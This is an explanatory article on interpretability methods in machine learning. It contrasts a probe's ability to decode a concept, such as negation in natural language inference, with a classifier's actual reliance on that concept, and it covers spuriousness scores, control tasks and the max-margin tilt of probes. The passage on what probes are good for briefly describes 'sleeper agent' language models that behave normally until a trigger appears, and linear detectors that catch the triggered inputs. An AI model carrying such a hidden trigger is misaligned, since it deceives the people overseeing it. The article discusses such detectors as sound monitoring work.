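# Spuriousness scores: measuring whether a classifier uses a concept, as opposed to whether a probe can find it

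## What is the difference between encoding a concept and using it?

A spuriousness score estimates how far a machine-learning classifier relies on a property of its input that should not determine the answer. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proposed it in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* because the older tool, the probe, does not measure this reliance. A probe is a small second classifier that researchers train to predict some property, such as the gender of a tweet's author, from the numbers that the first classifier computes internally. A successful probe shows that those numbers encode gender, but they can do so without gender affecting the first classifier's decisions. The spuriousness score therefore uses the first classifier's predictions on examples where a misleading correlation does not hold.

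### A classifier that detects contradictions

A classifier can be trained to decide whether one sentence, the hypothesis, contradicts another, the premise. This is a simplified form of natural language inference, a standard task in which the hypothesis may follow from the premise (entailment), contradict it, or do neither (neutral). Kumar and colleagues merge entailment and neutral into one class, so the label y_m is +1 for a contradiction and −1 otherwise. The m stands for main task, the task the classifier is trained to do.

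The classifier has two parts. The encoder turns the pair of sentences into a list of numbers, the representation z, and the head, a small final layer, turns z into a prediction. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments on real text, the encoder is RoBERTa, a language model already trained on a large amount of text. The head multiplies each number in z by a weight, adds up the products and converts the totals into probabilities. The head's only input is z, and its weights determine how much each number in z affects the prediction. A number with a weight of zero has no effect on the prediction, however much information it carries.

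A concept is any property of the input that can be named. Here the concept is whether the hypothesis contains a negation word (*nobody*, *no*, *never* or *nothing*), and the label y_p is +1 if it does and −1 otherwise.

Negation words are common in contradictions because of how crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) explain in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that workers received a premise and had to write one hypothesis that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. A quick way to write a false sentence is to negate something. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) gives the example of a premise about a boy in a large pool and the hypothesis "Nobody is in a pool". In that paper's data, every hypothesis containing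 the words "nobody is" is labeled a contradiction.

Habits like this make many labels predictable without the premise. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It chose the correct label out of three for 67% of the test examples in SNLI, a collection built on photo captions, and for about 53% in MultiNLI, which draws on many genres. Always choosing the most common label would have been right about 35% of the time. The classifier couldn't detect a contradiction without the premise, so its success had to come from the workers' habits of phrasing, including their use of negation.

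Negation is a spurious concept for this task because it correlates with the main-task label in the data but should not determine the prediction. Across the sample as a whole, contradictions have too many negation words and the other classes too few, but Gururangan and colleagues stress that this does not make any single example wrong. The same pattern occurs in images. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) assembled a set of bird photographs in which 95% of the waterbirds appear against water, so a classifier can do well on most of them by using the background.

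### Majority groups, minority groups and κ

Two binary labels divide the examples into four groups. Sagawa and colleagues marked the negation words in a MultiNLI training set of 206,175 pairs, and *Modeling the Q-Diversity in a Min-max Play Game for Robust Optimization* (2023) lists the counts for each label. The counts below merge entailment and neutral.

| | Negation word (y_p = +1) | No negation word (y_p = −1) |
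|---|---|---|
| **Contradiction (y_m = +1)** | 11,158 (majority) | 57,498 (minority) |
| **No contradiction (y_m = −1)** | 3,513 (minority) | 134,006 (majority) |

Contradictions with a negation word and non-contradictions without one follow the usual correlation. These are the majority groups, together called S_maj. Contradictions without a negation word and non-contradictions with one break the correlation, and these are the minority groups, S_min. The names refer to combined size, with 145,164 examples in S_maj and 61,011 in S_min. A single minority group can still be larger than a majority group, as contradictions without a negation word outnumber those with one by five to one.

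The division matters because a classifier that relies on negation will make its mistakes in S_min, and average accuracy can hide them. Sagawa and colleagues kept the three labels separate, which gave them six groups, and trained the language model BERT on this data in the standard way. It classified 82.5% of test pairs correctly overall and 65.7% in its worst group.

The predictive correlation, κ (kappa), is the share of examples on which the two labels agree:

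κ = size of S_maj ÷ (size of S_maj + size of S_min)

Kumar and colleagues let it run from 0.5, for no correlation, to 1, where the labels always agree. They build versions of each dataset with different values of κ by changing the sizes of S_maj and S_min. (Cohen's kappa, a better-known statistic, subtracts the agreement that would arise by chance. This one does not.)

For the table above, κ is 0.70, which makes the link look stronger than it is. Only a third of the pairs are contradictions and only 7% of the hypotheses have a negation word, so the two labels would agree on 64% of the pairs even if they were unrelated, mostly because both would be −1. A κ of 0.5 can safely be read as "no correlation" only when at least one of the labels splits evenly. The link is clearer from the columns of the table, where 76% of the hypotheses with a negation word are contradictions, compared with 30% of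 those without.

### Reading a concept out of the representation

To find out whether z carries the negation concept, a researcher freezes the classifier, runs a set of sentence pairs through the encoder and records z and y_p for each pair. The researcher then trains the probe to predict y_p from z and measures its accuracy on new pairs. A concept is decodable if the probe predicts it from the representation better than chance. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that this accuracy depends on the original classifier, the choice of probe and the data used for each.

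The accuracy a probe needs to beat chance depends on how common the concept is in the data. On the MultiNLI pairs, a probe that had learned nothing and always answered "no negation word" would be right 93% of the time, so 93% accuracy would be worthless there, though it would be impressive on data with equal numbers of pairs with and without negation words. Belinkov also describes comparisons with encoders whose weights are random. Probes recover a significant amount of information even from those encoders, so a good score does not by itself show that training put the concept into the representation.

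Neuroscientists trained probes on recordings of brain activity before machine-learning researchers did. *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) describes a problem that neuroscientists call "decoding from the retina". A powerful enough decoder could identify objects from activity in the retina, since everything a person sees passes through it, but this wouldn't show that the retina recognises objects. The problem is worse for negation because the concept label comes from a search for four words, so a few lines of code can decode it perfectly from the raw text, before any classifier has processed it.

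Probing nonetheless became a standard method. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that probing flourished from 2016 to 2019 and produced a large catalogue of information present in networks' activations. They add that researchers still have to think carefully about what they can conclude from the presence of information.

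### What counts as use

A classifier uses a concept, or relies on it, if changing the concept in the input, with all else fixed, would change the classifier's output. Kumar and colleagues define a related idea for z, which is computed before the output. They call a number in z "concept-causal" if changing the concept in the input changes that number. If z contains no such number, no head can use the concept. If it does, whether the classifier uses the concept depends on the head's weights.

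The definition requires a change of wording that leaves the correct answer the same, which is hard to make in real text. Replacing "Nobody" with "Somebody" in the sentence about the pool removes the contradiction, so a classifier should change its answer. Suppose instead that the premise is that an office is open every hour of every day. Then "The office is always open" and "The office is never closed" both follow from it, and only the second has a negation word. If a classifier labels only the second a contradiction, it has probably relied on the word "never", though "closed" is also new and could be the cause. Kumar and colleagues avoid this problem by using artificial text, where they can apply the definition directly with a measure they call Delta Prob.

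The everyday word "represent" doesn't distinguish between information that can be decoded from a system and information the system uses, and philosophers disagree about whether representation requires use. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), one of the philosopher Harding's conditions for representation is that the system uses the information to perform the task at hand. The paper's objection is that tying representation to a particular task makes claims about it less general, so they explain less. Keeping "decodable" and "uses" as separate terms avoids this disagreement.

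### Three heads on one representation

To make the difference exact, suppose a classifier's representation consists of two numbers. The first, z_m, is +1 if the hypothesis contradicts the premise and −1 if it does not. The second, z_p, is +1 if the hypothesis has a negation word and −1 if it does not. The correct answer is the sign of z_m. Kumar and colleagues assume a similarly clean division between task features and concept features in their proofs, though real encoders aren't guaranteed to have one.

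Now put three different heads on this representation. Each computes a total and answers "contradiction" if the total is positive.

- Head A: z_m
- Head B: z_m + 2 z_p
- Head C: z_m + 0.5 z_p

| Group | z_m | z_p | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction, negation word (majority) | +1 | +1 | +1 | +3 | +1.5 |
| Contradiction, no negation word (minority) | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 (wrong) | +0.5 |
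| No contradiction, negation word (minority) | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 (wrong) | −0.5 |
| No contradiction, no negation word (majority) | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 | −1.5 |

A probe for negation can score 100% by copying z_p. It gets this score whichever head sits on top, because it is trained only on pairs of z and y_p, which are identical for all three classifiers. A more powerful probe or a larger dataset therefore would not help to tell A from B.

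Flipping z_p while holding z_m fixed tests whether a classifier uses z_p. A's total does not change, but B's changes by 4, which always reverses its answer. B is therefore a negation detector, even though its output is labeled "contradiction". On data with κ = 0.9 it would still be right 90% of the time, so someone who saw only its accuracy might think it a decent classifier.

C is an awkward case because by the definition it uses negation, yet it answers all four kinds of input correctly. Flipping negation changes its output, moving the total by 1, but the total never crosses zero. The flip still reduces C's margin for error. If the evidence for a contradiction were weaker, with z_m at 0.3 instead of 1, the absence of a negation word would lower the total to −0.2 and C would get the answer wrong.

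All three heads in the example share a fixed encoder, but developers often train the encoder and the head together. In that case, how easily a concept can be decoded from z may hint at whether the head uses it. Belinkov cites 2021 work by Lovering and colleagues in which the model's predictions tended to agree more with properties that were easier to extract.

A probe's success at decoding a concept is unreliable evidence that the model uses it. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that hierarchical relations between concepts could be decoded in all four language models tested, but the effect of intervening on them varied a great deal. In one model, Qwen3 14B, the relation was often reasonably easy to decode from directions in the representation that had only weak control over the words the model predicted. An accurate probe may also find the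 wrong direction for a variable that a network does use. In *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), plain least-squares probes decoded their target in a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, but intervening along the directions they found did not affect the output as it should have, even when the probes had exhaustive data.

For all three heads, the representation encodes the concept and the probe's accuracy is 100%. But the prediction depends on the concept only for heads B and C, so whether a concept is encoded and whether it is used are separate questions.

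## Can a concept be decoded from a classifier that has no need of it?

In the example with three heads, we assumed that the representation carried negation. Real encoders learn their representations in training, and one might expect training to keep only what helps with the task. If so, a concept that remained in the representation would probably be one the classifier needs.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained classifiers on tweets to predict either sentiment or whether the tweet mentioned another user. They balanced the training data so that the author's race, gender and age had no correlation with the answer. A second network, trained on the classifiers' representations, still recovered race with 64.5% accuracy from the sentiment classifier and 71.5% from the mention classifier. Its accuracy for gender and age was about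 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Elazar and Goldberg concluded that the classifiers' decisions probably depend on these attributes. But the attributes had no obvious use for prediction in the balanced data, so training may simply leave unneeded information in place.

### Training data in which the concept never varies

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested that possibility by making a concept useless to a classifier and then probing for it. Their task was three-label natural language inference on MultiNLI, and one of their concepts was the tense of a sentence's main verb. They used a parser to select the pairs in which both sentences are in the past tense, 69,652 of the 392,702 training pairs, and trained classifiers on those alone. Every sentence in this "control dataset" has the same tense, so tense can't help a classifier tell a contradiction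 from an entailment. They built two more control datasets in the same way, one in which every subject is singular and one in which every direct object is singular.

For comparison, they trained classifiers on the same number of pairs from ordinary MultiNLI, where tense varies. They then froze all the encoders and trained a probe on each, using a separate set of sentences in both tenses. The simplest encoder, a bag of words, adds up the words' embeddings (a list of numbers for each word) and ignores word order. The other three are BiLSTMs, networks that read a sentence word by word in both directions, and differ in how they condense the results into one representation. The table shows the tense probe's percentage accuracy; guessing would give 50.

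| Encoder | Pretrained embeddings, mixed tenses | Pretrained embeddings, all past | Random embeddings, mixed tenses | Random embeddings, all past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 82.4 | 82.2 | 61.3 | 61.4 |
| BiLSTM, average | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| BiLSTM, maximum | 81.1 | 81.0 | 61.1 | 61.5 |
| BiLSTM, last state | 80.4 | 78.4 | 63.9 | 62.9 |

With pretrained embeddings, the probe recovered tense from the bag-of-words encoder with about 82% accuracy, whether or not tense could have helped the classifier. Results for subject and object number were similar. Across all three properties and four encoders, holding the property constant never lowered the probe's accuracy by more than 2.6 points, and in two cases accuracy rose slightly. Memorised vocabulary can't explain this, because Ravichander and colleagues made sure that the words revealing tense in the probe's training sentences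 did not appear in its test sentences.

Two problems weaken the comparison between the two kinds of training data. First, nobody knows how much tense helps on ordinary MultiNLI. If it helps very little, neither classifier needed it, and we would expect similar figures. Second, the parser makes mistakes. Its tense labels matched those of an existing benchmark for 89% of sentences, so some present-tense sentences probably got into the all-past data. Even so, the probe reached 82% on a classifier that had almost nothing to gain from tense, so decoding a concept from a classifier doesn't show that the classifier needs it.

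Ravichander and colleagues found that a concept can be decoded from a classifier even though training never rewarded the classifier for using it. They did not test use directly, by changing the tense of a sentence and observing the output. A classifier trained only on past-tense sentences might give any output for a present-tense one.

### Where the information came from

The classifiers with pretrained embeddings did not start from nothing. Their embeddings came from GloVe, a published set whose makers had already trained it on a large amount of text, and embeddings of this kind can already differ between "walks" and "walked". When Ravichander and colleagues trained on all of MultiNLI, replacing GloVe with random starting embeddings lowered the bag-of-words tense probe from 83.7% to 60.1%. That removes about 70% of its advantage over guessing. Most of what the probe read as tense had apparently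 come from an earlier training run on a different task. (The classifier with random embeddings was also worse at its own task, at 57.0% against 62.2%, so part of the fall may just reflect a poorer encoder.)

Without GloVe, accuracy on subject number fell only from 76.9% to 67.0%, and the two right-hand columns of the table are well above 50% and almost the same. Part of the remaining accuracy may come from the encoder's design. A random embedding still identifies its word, so a sum of such embeddings contains some information about which words occurred.

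Experiments on images show more clearly how much information is present before training. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) generated pictures that varied independently in shape, texture and color. A linear probe on the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, identified the color perfectly. Training the network to recognize one of the three features made the other two harder to decode, but probes could still decode them better than chance. Training therefore discards some of the information the network doesn't need, but far from all of it.

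### A letter that carries no meaning

Ravichander and colleagues invented a task so that there would be no doubt about what it requires. The premise and hypothesis are strings of the letters *a* and *b*, up to 30 letters long, and the hypothesis follows from the premise if both begin with the same letter. The researchers inserted a *c* somewhere after the first letter of some strings, following one of four rules, and trained a probe to detect it. In the probe's data they placed the *c* at random, so that the probe couldn't use the first letter to predict whether a *c* was present.

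| Condition | Strings that receive a *c* | Accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Half of all strings, at random | 90.3% |
| Uncorrelated | Premises that begin with *a* | 93.6% |
| Partial | Premises and hypotheses that begin with *a* | 91.1% |
| Full | Both strings, whenever the hypothesis follows | 100% |

The classifier reached 100% accuracy on its own task in all four conditions. In the "noise" condition, the *c* is unrelated to the answer and to the rest of the string, yet the probe still detected it with 90.3% accuracy. Ravichander and colleagues call this incidental encoding. Usefulness made some difference, since the probe was perfect in the full condition, where the *c* alone reveals the answer. Still, someone who got 90% from a probe on a real classifier would be unlikely to guess that the concept was noise.

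When Ravichander and colleagues varied the encoder from 10 to 600 units, the smaller encoders kept less information about the concept while doing just as well on the task. This fits the explanation that ordinary training penalizes wrong answers but not unneeded information, so an encoder with spare capacity has no pressure to drop it. The size of the probe mattered much less. Probes with one or two hidden layers of 10 to 1,000 units all did far better than chance, and the larger ones were not reliably better, so an overpowered probe does not explain why the concept could be decoded.

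These were small encoders that read short strings or single sentences. Later studies, including *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), look for the gap in large language models. Ravichander and colleagues also point out that a successful probe shows only that the model encodes something correlated with the concept, which may not be the concept itself.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe is itself a trained classifier, so its success at decoding a concept might be due largely to its own training. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces a check for this, called a control task, which changes the labels the probe has to learn but leaves the original classifier and its training data unchanged.

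They probed ELMo, a language model that gives each word a representation depending on its context, for parts of speech, with 45 possible tags. For the control task they drew a tag at random for each word in the vocabulary and applied it to every occurrence of that word. "Dog" might become an adverb wherever it appears. Such labels follow no grammatical rule, so a probe can learn them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. Hewitt and Liang then define:

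selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The hidden layer added only a tenth of a point of accuracy on real parts of speech, but it greatly increased the probe's capacity to memorize. Cutting the layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, is a popular way of restraining probes, but it did not reliably improve selectivity.

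Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognize from the first layer, which helps a probe that memorizes. Probes on an untrained version of the network reached 96.3% accuracy, so accuracy alone would suggest that ELMo's second layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech. But the selectivity of those probes was 20.6, well below that of probes on either trained layer.

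None of this shows whether a classifier uses the concept. Selectivity depends on the probe and the representation, so it would be the same for heads A and B in the earlier example. Working with real data, Ravichander and colleagues took precautions against memorized words, and their tense probe still found a property that the training task did not reward.

Control tasks have limits even for their own purpose. Belinkov notes that they suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. Test sentences are usually new, so a probe that has memorized a random label for each training sentence gains nothing from it on the test, and the control would always look reassuring. Researchers can avoid this problem if they know which shortcut the probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes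 internal states from different points in a language model's written reasoning, where a probe could do well just by working out how far along a state was. Its control therefore gives all states at the same position the same random label.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether random labels isolate the probe's contribution. The paper's probe scored 74.5% on a control version of part-of-speech tagging, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The objection seems to me right and only partly dependent on that result, because a probe has to recognize a word before it can recall the word's random tag, and some representations make that easier than others.

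In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), Voita and Titov proposed a different measure, an estimate of how many bits it would take to send the concept labels to someone who already has the representations. The message is short if the concept is easy to extract and long if the probe has to memorize the labels. Ease of extraction is a property of the representation, not of the head.

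### What probes are good for

The best argument for probes is that a representation often has more than one user. A company may train an encoder for sentiment and later attach a new head for another purpose, or pass the representations to someone else. Even if the sentiment head doesn't use race, a later head could. Ravichander and colleagues accept the use of probes to find such information, and Barez and colleagues list audits for sensitive information among the appropriate uses. Treated as an audit, Elazar and Goldberg's figures are a sound warning, because anyone who held those tweet representations could have predicted the writers' race better than chance.

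Monitoring is similar, since a monitor needs only a reliable signal. Barez and colleagues describe work from 2024 on "sleeper agents", language models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the input. A simple linear detector ranked triggered inputs above normal ones more than 99% of the time. The detector did not need to use the same information that drives the bad behavior.

Probes run before training or fine-tuning can also help forecast which features a classifier will come to use. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports that the link Lovering and colleagues found between extractability and predictions also holds for extractability measured before fine-tuning. The features a model comes to use depend on how extractable they are after pretraining and on the evidence in the later training data. Hermann and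 Lampinen found a similar pattern in images. When two features predicted the label equally well, training favored the one that had been easier to decode from the untrained network, so it favored color over shape and shape over texture.

*Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing* (2022) uses as few as three probe results to predict how well language models will do after further training. The researchers tried all 95,284 combinations of three from 84 candidates and reported the best, so a set chosen in advance would probably do worse.

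### When a failed probe is evidence

Ravichander and colleagues discuss probing a classifier for a property it might need, and write that "a negative result here can be more meaningful than a positive one," because a head can't pass on information that its input lacks. But a failed probe shows only that one kind of probe, with a certain amount of data, did not find the concept. Barez and colleagues list "the concept is not encoded" among the conclusions that low probe accuracy does not support.

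Probe accuracy can be a poor guide to what a network uses, as an experiment on counting shows. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes them together, to count up to ten shapes. They ran it on an image with two objects and on the same image with one object removed. Then they copied the numbers computed for the remaining object's patches from the two-object run into the one-object run. In the middle layers, this changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though linear probes could decode the count from such patches only weakly. In the final layers, the probes exceeded 90% accuracy, but copying the patches no longer had an effect.

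However, the weak probe's task was harder than the copying experiment's. The probe had to predict the exact count out of ten, while a rough indication of "more objects" could be enough to change the answer from 1 to 2. Huang and Chang's tests with three and four objects support this reading, since copying often raised the answer without reaching the correct total. The middle-layer patches probably held coarse information about the count that the probe, with its exact labels, was poorly suited to detect.

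A failed probe is more informative when the probe can extract at least as much as the next part of the network can. Ivanova and colleagues observe that a linear probe is a poor substitute for the next layer if that layer is nonlinear, as most are in language models. Hewitt and Liang found that their simplest probes could not recover some of ELMo's information about sentence structure, so it is worth trying a nonlinear probe after a linear one fails. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports this check for one transformer layer where a linear probe had scored only 0.560. A probe with a hidden layer scored 0.525, which makes it less likely that the linear probe was just too simple.

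A linear probe is a natural match for the representation z, which goes straight into a linear head. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) shows that if no linear probe can predict a binary concept from z, then the answers of a linear head that chooses between two classes can't reveal the concept either. The idea behind the proof is that a linear head whose answers revealed the concept would itself be a successful linear probe. The proof covers a simplified family of classifiers that output only two levels of confidence.

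The guarantee fails with more than two classes. Suppose the examples form four equal clusters at the corners of a square, and the concept is present at two opposite corners and absent at the other two. A linear probe trained to give accurate probabilities can do no better than predict 50% for every example. But a linear head with four classes can identify each corner, and the corner determines whether the concept is present. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that this can happen more generally, so a failed linear probe is much weaker evidence about a three-way classifier for entailment, contradiction and neutral than about the two-way version.

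A classifier can use a concept, in this report's sense, even if its representation contains no information about that concept. In the string task, suppose that z is a single number, +1 if the two strings begin with the same letter and −1 if they do not, and that all combinations of first letters are equally common. No probe could determine from z whether the premise begins with *a*, because it does in half of the matching pairs and half of the non-matching pairs. Yet changing only the premise's first letter always reverses the classifier's answer.

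## Why does an accurate probe respond to features other than its concept?

Ordinary training doesn't restrict a probe to the parts of the representation that depend on the concept. If the concept is correlated with the task label, the probe can use task features to predict the concept, just as the classifier can use the concept to predict the task label. For example, a probe for negation may rely on features in z that distinguish contradictions from other pairs.

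The most obvious reason is that using a feature correlated with the concept makes the probe more accurate. But a probe can also respond to a correlated feature when doing so doesn't improve its accuracy.

### A probe that finds a missing concept

Kumar and colleagues tested probes on classifiers that had no reason to use the concept. They trained a contradiction classifier only on pairs without negation words and froze it. Then they trained probes for negation on its representations, with data at different values of κ. At κ = 0.5 the probe was about 50% accurate, no better than guessing, but its accuracy rose with κ. The same happened with their artificial text, where the classifier detects number words such as "fifteen" and the concept is the length of the sentence.

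Probe accuracy rises with κ because the representation carries the answer to the main task, which matches the negation label for a share κ of the pairs. If the classifier were always right, a probe that copied its answer would reach 80% accuracy at κ = 0.8 without any information about negation. A researcher who saw only this accuracy would probably conclude that the representation encodes negation.

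The result at κ = 0.5 is a little surprising, since Ravichander and colleagues could still decode tense from classifiers trained on only one tense. Kumar and colleagues used a linear probe and 10,000 examples, so the probe may have missed some remaining information about negation. This doesn't affect the main point, because the probe's accuracy still depended on κ even though the representations all came from the same frozen classifier.

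Kumar and colleagues also probed a representation that did contain the concept. The probe's accuracy was about 94.5% at κ = 0.5 and rose with κ, so the correlated task feature made the concept look more strongly encoded than it was. Their spuriousness score for probes, which swaps the roles of the two labels, also rose with κ.

In both experiments, the probe could gain accuracy from the task feature because the concept's features were missing or imperfect. Kumar and colleagues prove that a common type of probe can still use the task feature even when the concept's features alone would give it perfect accuracy.

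### A wider margin with the same accuracy

Their result, Lemma 3.1, is about a linear probe under conditions that should make its job easy. The encoder is frozen, and its representation is "disentangled", which means that z splits into task features z_m and concept features z_p, with no number depending on both. The concept features alone separate the examples perfectly. The representation is also centered on zero, so the probe needs no constant term. It computes

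c(z) = w_m · z_m + w_p · z_p

and answers "present" if the total is positive. A clean probe sets w_m to zero.

The points where the total is exactly zero form the probe's decision boundary. With y_p equal to +1 or −1 as before, the distance of a correctly classified point from the boundary is

y_p c(z) ÷ ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The smallest such distance is the probe's margin, and the points at that distance are its margin points. Max-margin training chooses the weights with the largest margin. This is usually a sensible aim, because a wide margin leaves room for new examples to differ a little from the training examples.

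The remaining condition is that the task features alone must be enough to tell whether the concept is present for the margin points of the best clean probe. If z_m is a single number, it must have one sign for the margin points with the concept and the opposite sign for those without it. Other examples need not follow this pattern. Under these conditions, the max-margin probe gives the task features a nonzero weight.

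Four points, written as (z_m, z_p), are enough to show this. The points (0.5, 1) and (−1, 3) have the concept, while (−0.5, −1) and (1, −3) lack it. The sign of z_p classifies all four correctly. Each point without the concept is the negative of a point with it, so the two are equally far from the boundary and the table needs to show only one of them.

| Weights on (z_m, z_p) | Distance of (0.5, 1) | Distance of (−1, 3) | Margin | Accuracy |
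|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1), the clean probe | 1 | 3 | 1 | 100% |
| (0.447, 0.894), the max-margin probe | 1.118 | 2.236 | 1.118 | 100% |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1.1 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 100% |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The max-margin probe's weights are proportional to (0.5, 1), so it gives the task feature half as much weight as the concept feature. The weight on the task feature tilts the boundary away from the point (0.5, 1), which limits the clean probe's margin. The tilt also brings the boundary closer to the point (−1, 3), but that point was already farther away than the margin.

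If the sign of z_m gives the main-task label, the two labels agree for two of the four points, so κ is 0.5. The tilt therefore comes from the positions of the points alone. The probe gives z_m a positive weight even though the points with the concept have a mean z_m of −0.25. Balancing the four groups in the probe's training data would prevent the rise with κ described above, but not this tilt.

The tilt can make the probe misclassify new examples. At (−2.5, 1) the concept is present, but the probe's total is 0.5 × (−2.5) + 1 = −0.25, so it predicts "absent". Null-space removal, which deletes the direction a probe uses, would delete part of the task feature along with the concept.

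### Why a small tilt always helps

The proof generalizes what happens in the table. Kumar and colleagues start from the best clean probe and scale its weights so that y_p c(z) is exactly 1 for its margin points and more than 1 for all other points. Then they turn it slightly towards the task features:

c_α(z) = α (w_p · z_p) + ‖w_p‖ √(1 − α²) (e · z_m)

Here e is a unit vector along which the task features separate the margin points correctly, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Setting α to 1 gives the clean probe. The weight vector has the same length for every α, so a point with a higher value of y_p c_α(z) is also farther from the boundary.

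When the probe turns by an angle θ, with α = cos θ, the concept part of y_p c_α(z) for a margin point falls from 1 to α, while the task part adds a positive amount. For small angles, the gain outweighs the loss because the gain is proportional to θ and the loss is about θ²/2. In the four-point example, when the probe turns by 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, the point (0.5, 1) loses a distance of 0.005 from the concept part and gains 0.05 from the task part.

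Other points may end up closer to the boundary, since their task features can point the wrong way. But they all started at a distance above 1, and a small enough tilt keeps them above 1. Some tilted probe therefore has a larger margin than the best clean probe, so the max-margin probe can't be clean.

The lemma doesn't establish how large the tilt is, and it could be too small to notice in practice. But the lemma's condition on the margin points is easier to meet than Kumar and colleagues' name for it, "spurious correlation", suggests. If z_m contains at least as many numbers as there are margin points, some direction in it will almost always separate them, even if the numbers are pure noise. This may be the usual case in a representation with hundreds of numbers, like RoBERTa's. So the lemma gives good reason to expect some tilt in most probes, but experiments are needed to measure its size.

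Sometimes the probe doesn't tilt at all. Kumar and colleagues prove that when z_p is a single number, the max-margin probe uses the task features only if they separate the margin points of the clean probe. In the earlier example with three heads, z_m and z_p were both always +1 or −1, so the four groups lie at the corners of a square, and all four corners are margin points. Among the corners with the concept, z_m takes both signs, so it can't separate the margin points, and the max-margin probe is clean. It stays clean even at κ = 0.99, because the margin depends on where the points are and not on how many examples lie at each.

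### From the widest margin to ordinary training

Most researchers train linear probes with logistic loss and never mention margins. The loss on an example is log(1 + e^(−s)), where s = y_p c(z). This falls towards zero as s grows but never reaches it, so even when the probe classifies every training example correctly, gradient descent can keep reducing the loss by making the weights larger.

As the weights grow, the points closest to the probe's boundary increasingly determine each training step. Suppose the clean probe in the four-point example has grown to weights of (0, 10). Then s is 10 for (0.5, 1) and 30 for (−1, 3). An example's influence on the next step shrinks roughly as e^(−s), so the nearer point has almost 500 million times as much influence, and training tilts the probe in the direction that increases s for that point. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*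 (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that the direction of the weights converges to the max-margin solution from any starting point if the steps are small enough.

However, the convergence is extremely slow, with the remaining gap shrinking roughly in proportion to 1/log t after t steps. Soudry and colleagues also point out that the result is specific to gradient descent, and that Adam, a popular alternative that adapts the step size for each weight, has a different bias. A fixed penalty on large weights also generally leads to a different solution. The lemma therefore describes the limit of logistic training, and a real probe may stop training well before reaching it.

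Kumar and colleagues built on *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020), which looked in part at what happens early in training. In it, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur asked why image classifiers fail when a background changes, for example when a cow appears on sand instead of grass. They studied cases where the animal's shape is a perfect guide to the correct label and found two causes of failure. Neither is the common explanation, which is that shape is an imperfect guide, so the background adds useful information.

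Nagarajan and colleagues call the first a geometric skew. A linear classifier needs larger weights to fit more examples with y c(z) of at least 1, as they observed on two standard image datasets. If the classifier uses the background to fit the majority groups, its shape weights only have to fit the minority groups and can be much smaller. Let r be the length of the shape weights needed for the minority groups alone, divided by the length needed for all the examples. When the background feature is +1 or −1, its weight in the max-margin classifier lies between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1. If r is 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6, so changing the background shifts the total by at least 1.2, which is enough to reverse the answer for an example whose total was 1. If r is 0.8, the weight is at most 0.25.

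Kumar and colleagues' lemma drops three of this result's assumptions: the misleading feature can take more than two values, it can depend on the true feature within each class, and the required weights don't have to grow with the amount of data. However, the lemma doesn't bound the size of the weight. The same proof shows that the main-task classifier will use concept features under the corresponding conditions, even if the task features are sufficient.

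The second cause is a statistical skew, which depends on the number of examples in each group. When the weights start at zero, the first training step gives each feature a weight proportional to its average agreement with the label. On the square, where the max-margin classifier is clean, the misleading feature's weight is 2κ − 1 times the true feature's, or 0.8 times at κ = 0.9. Later steps reduce this ratio very slowly. Nagarajan and colleagues isolated the effect by duplicating the majority examples until they outnumbered the minority ten to one. Duplication doesn't change the geometry, but neural networks trained on the duplicated data relied more on the misleading feature.

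The two skews can move a probe's weights in opposite directions. In the four-point example, the first step of training moves the weights along (−0.25, 2), so a probe stopped very early has a small negative weight on z_m. A probe that trains for long enough has a positive weight on z_m. A probe's response to the task feature can therefore depend on when training stops, even though its accuracy is 100% throughout.

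### Probes for objects that respond to the background

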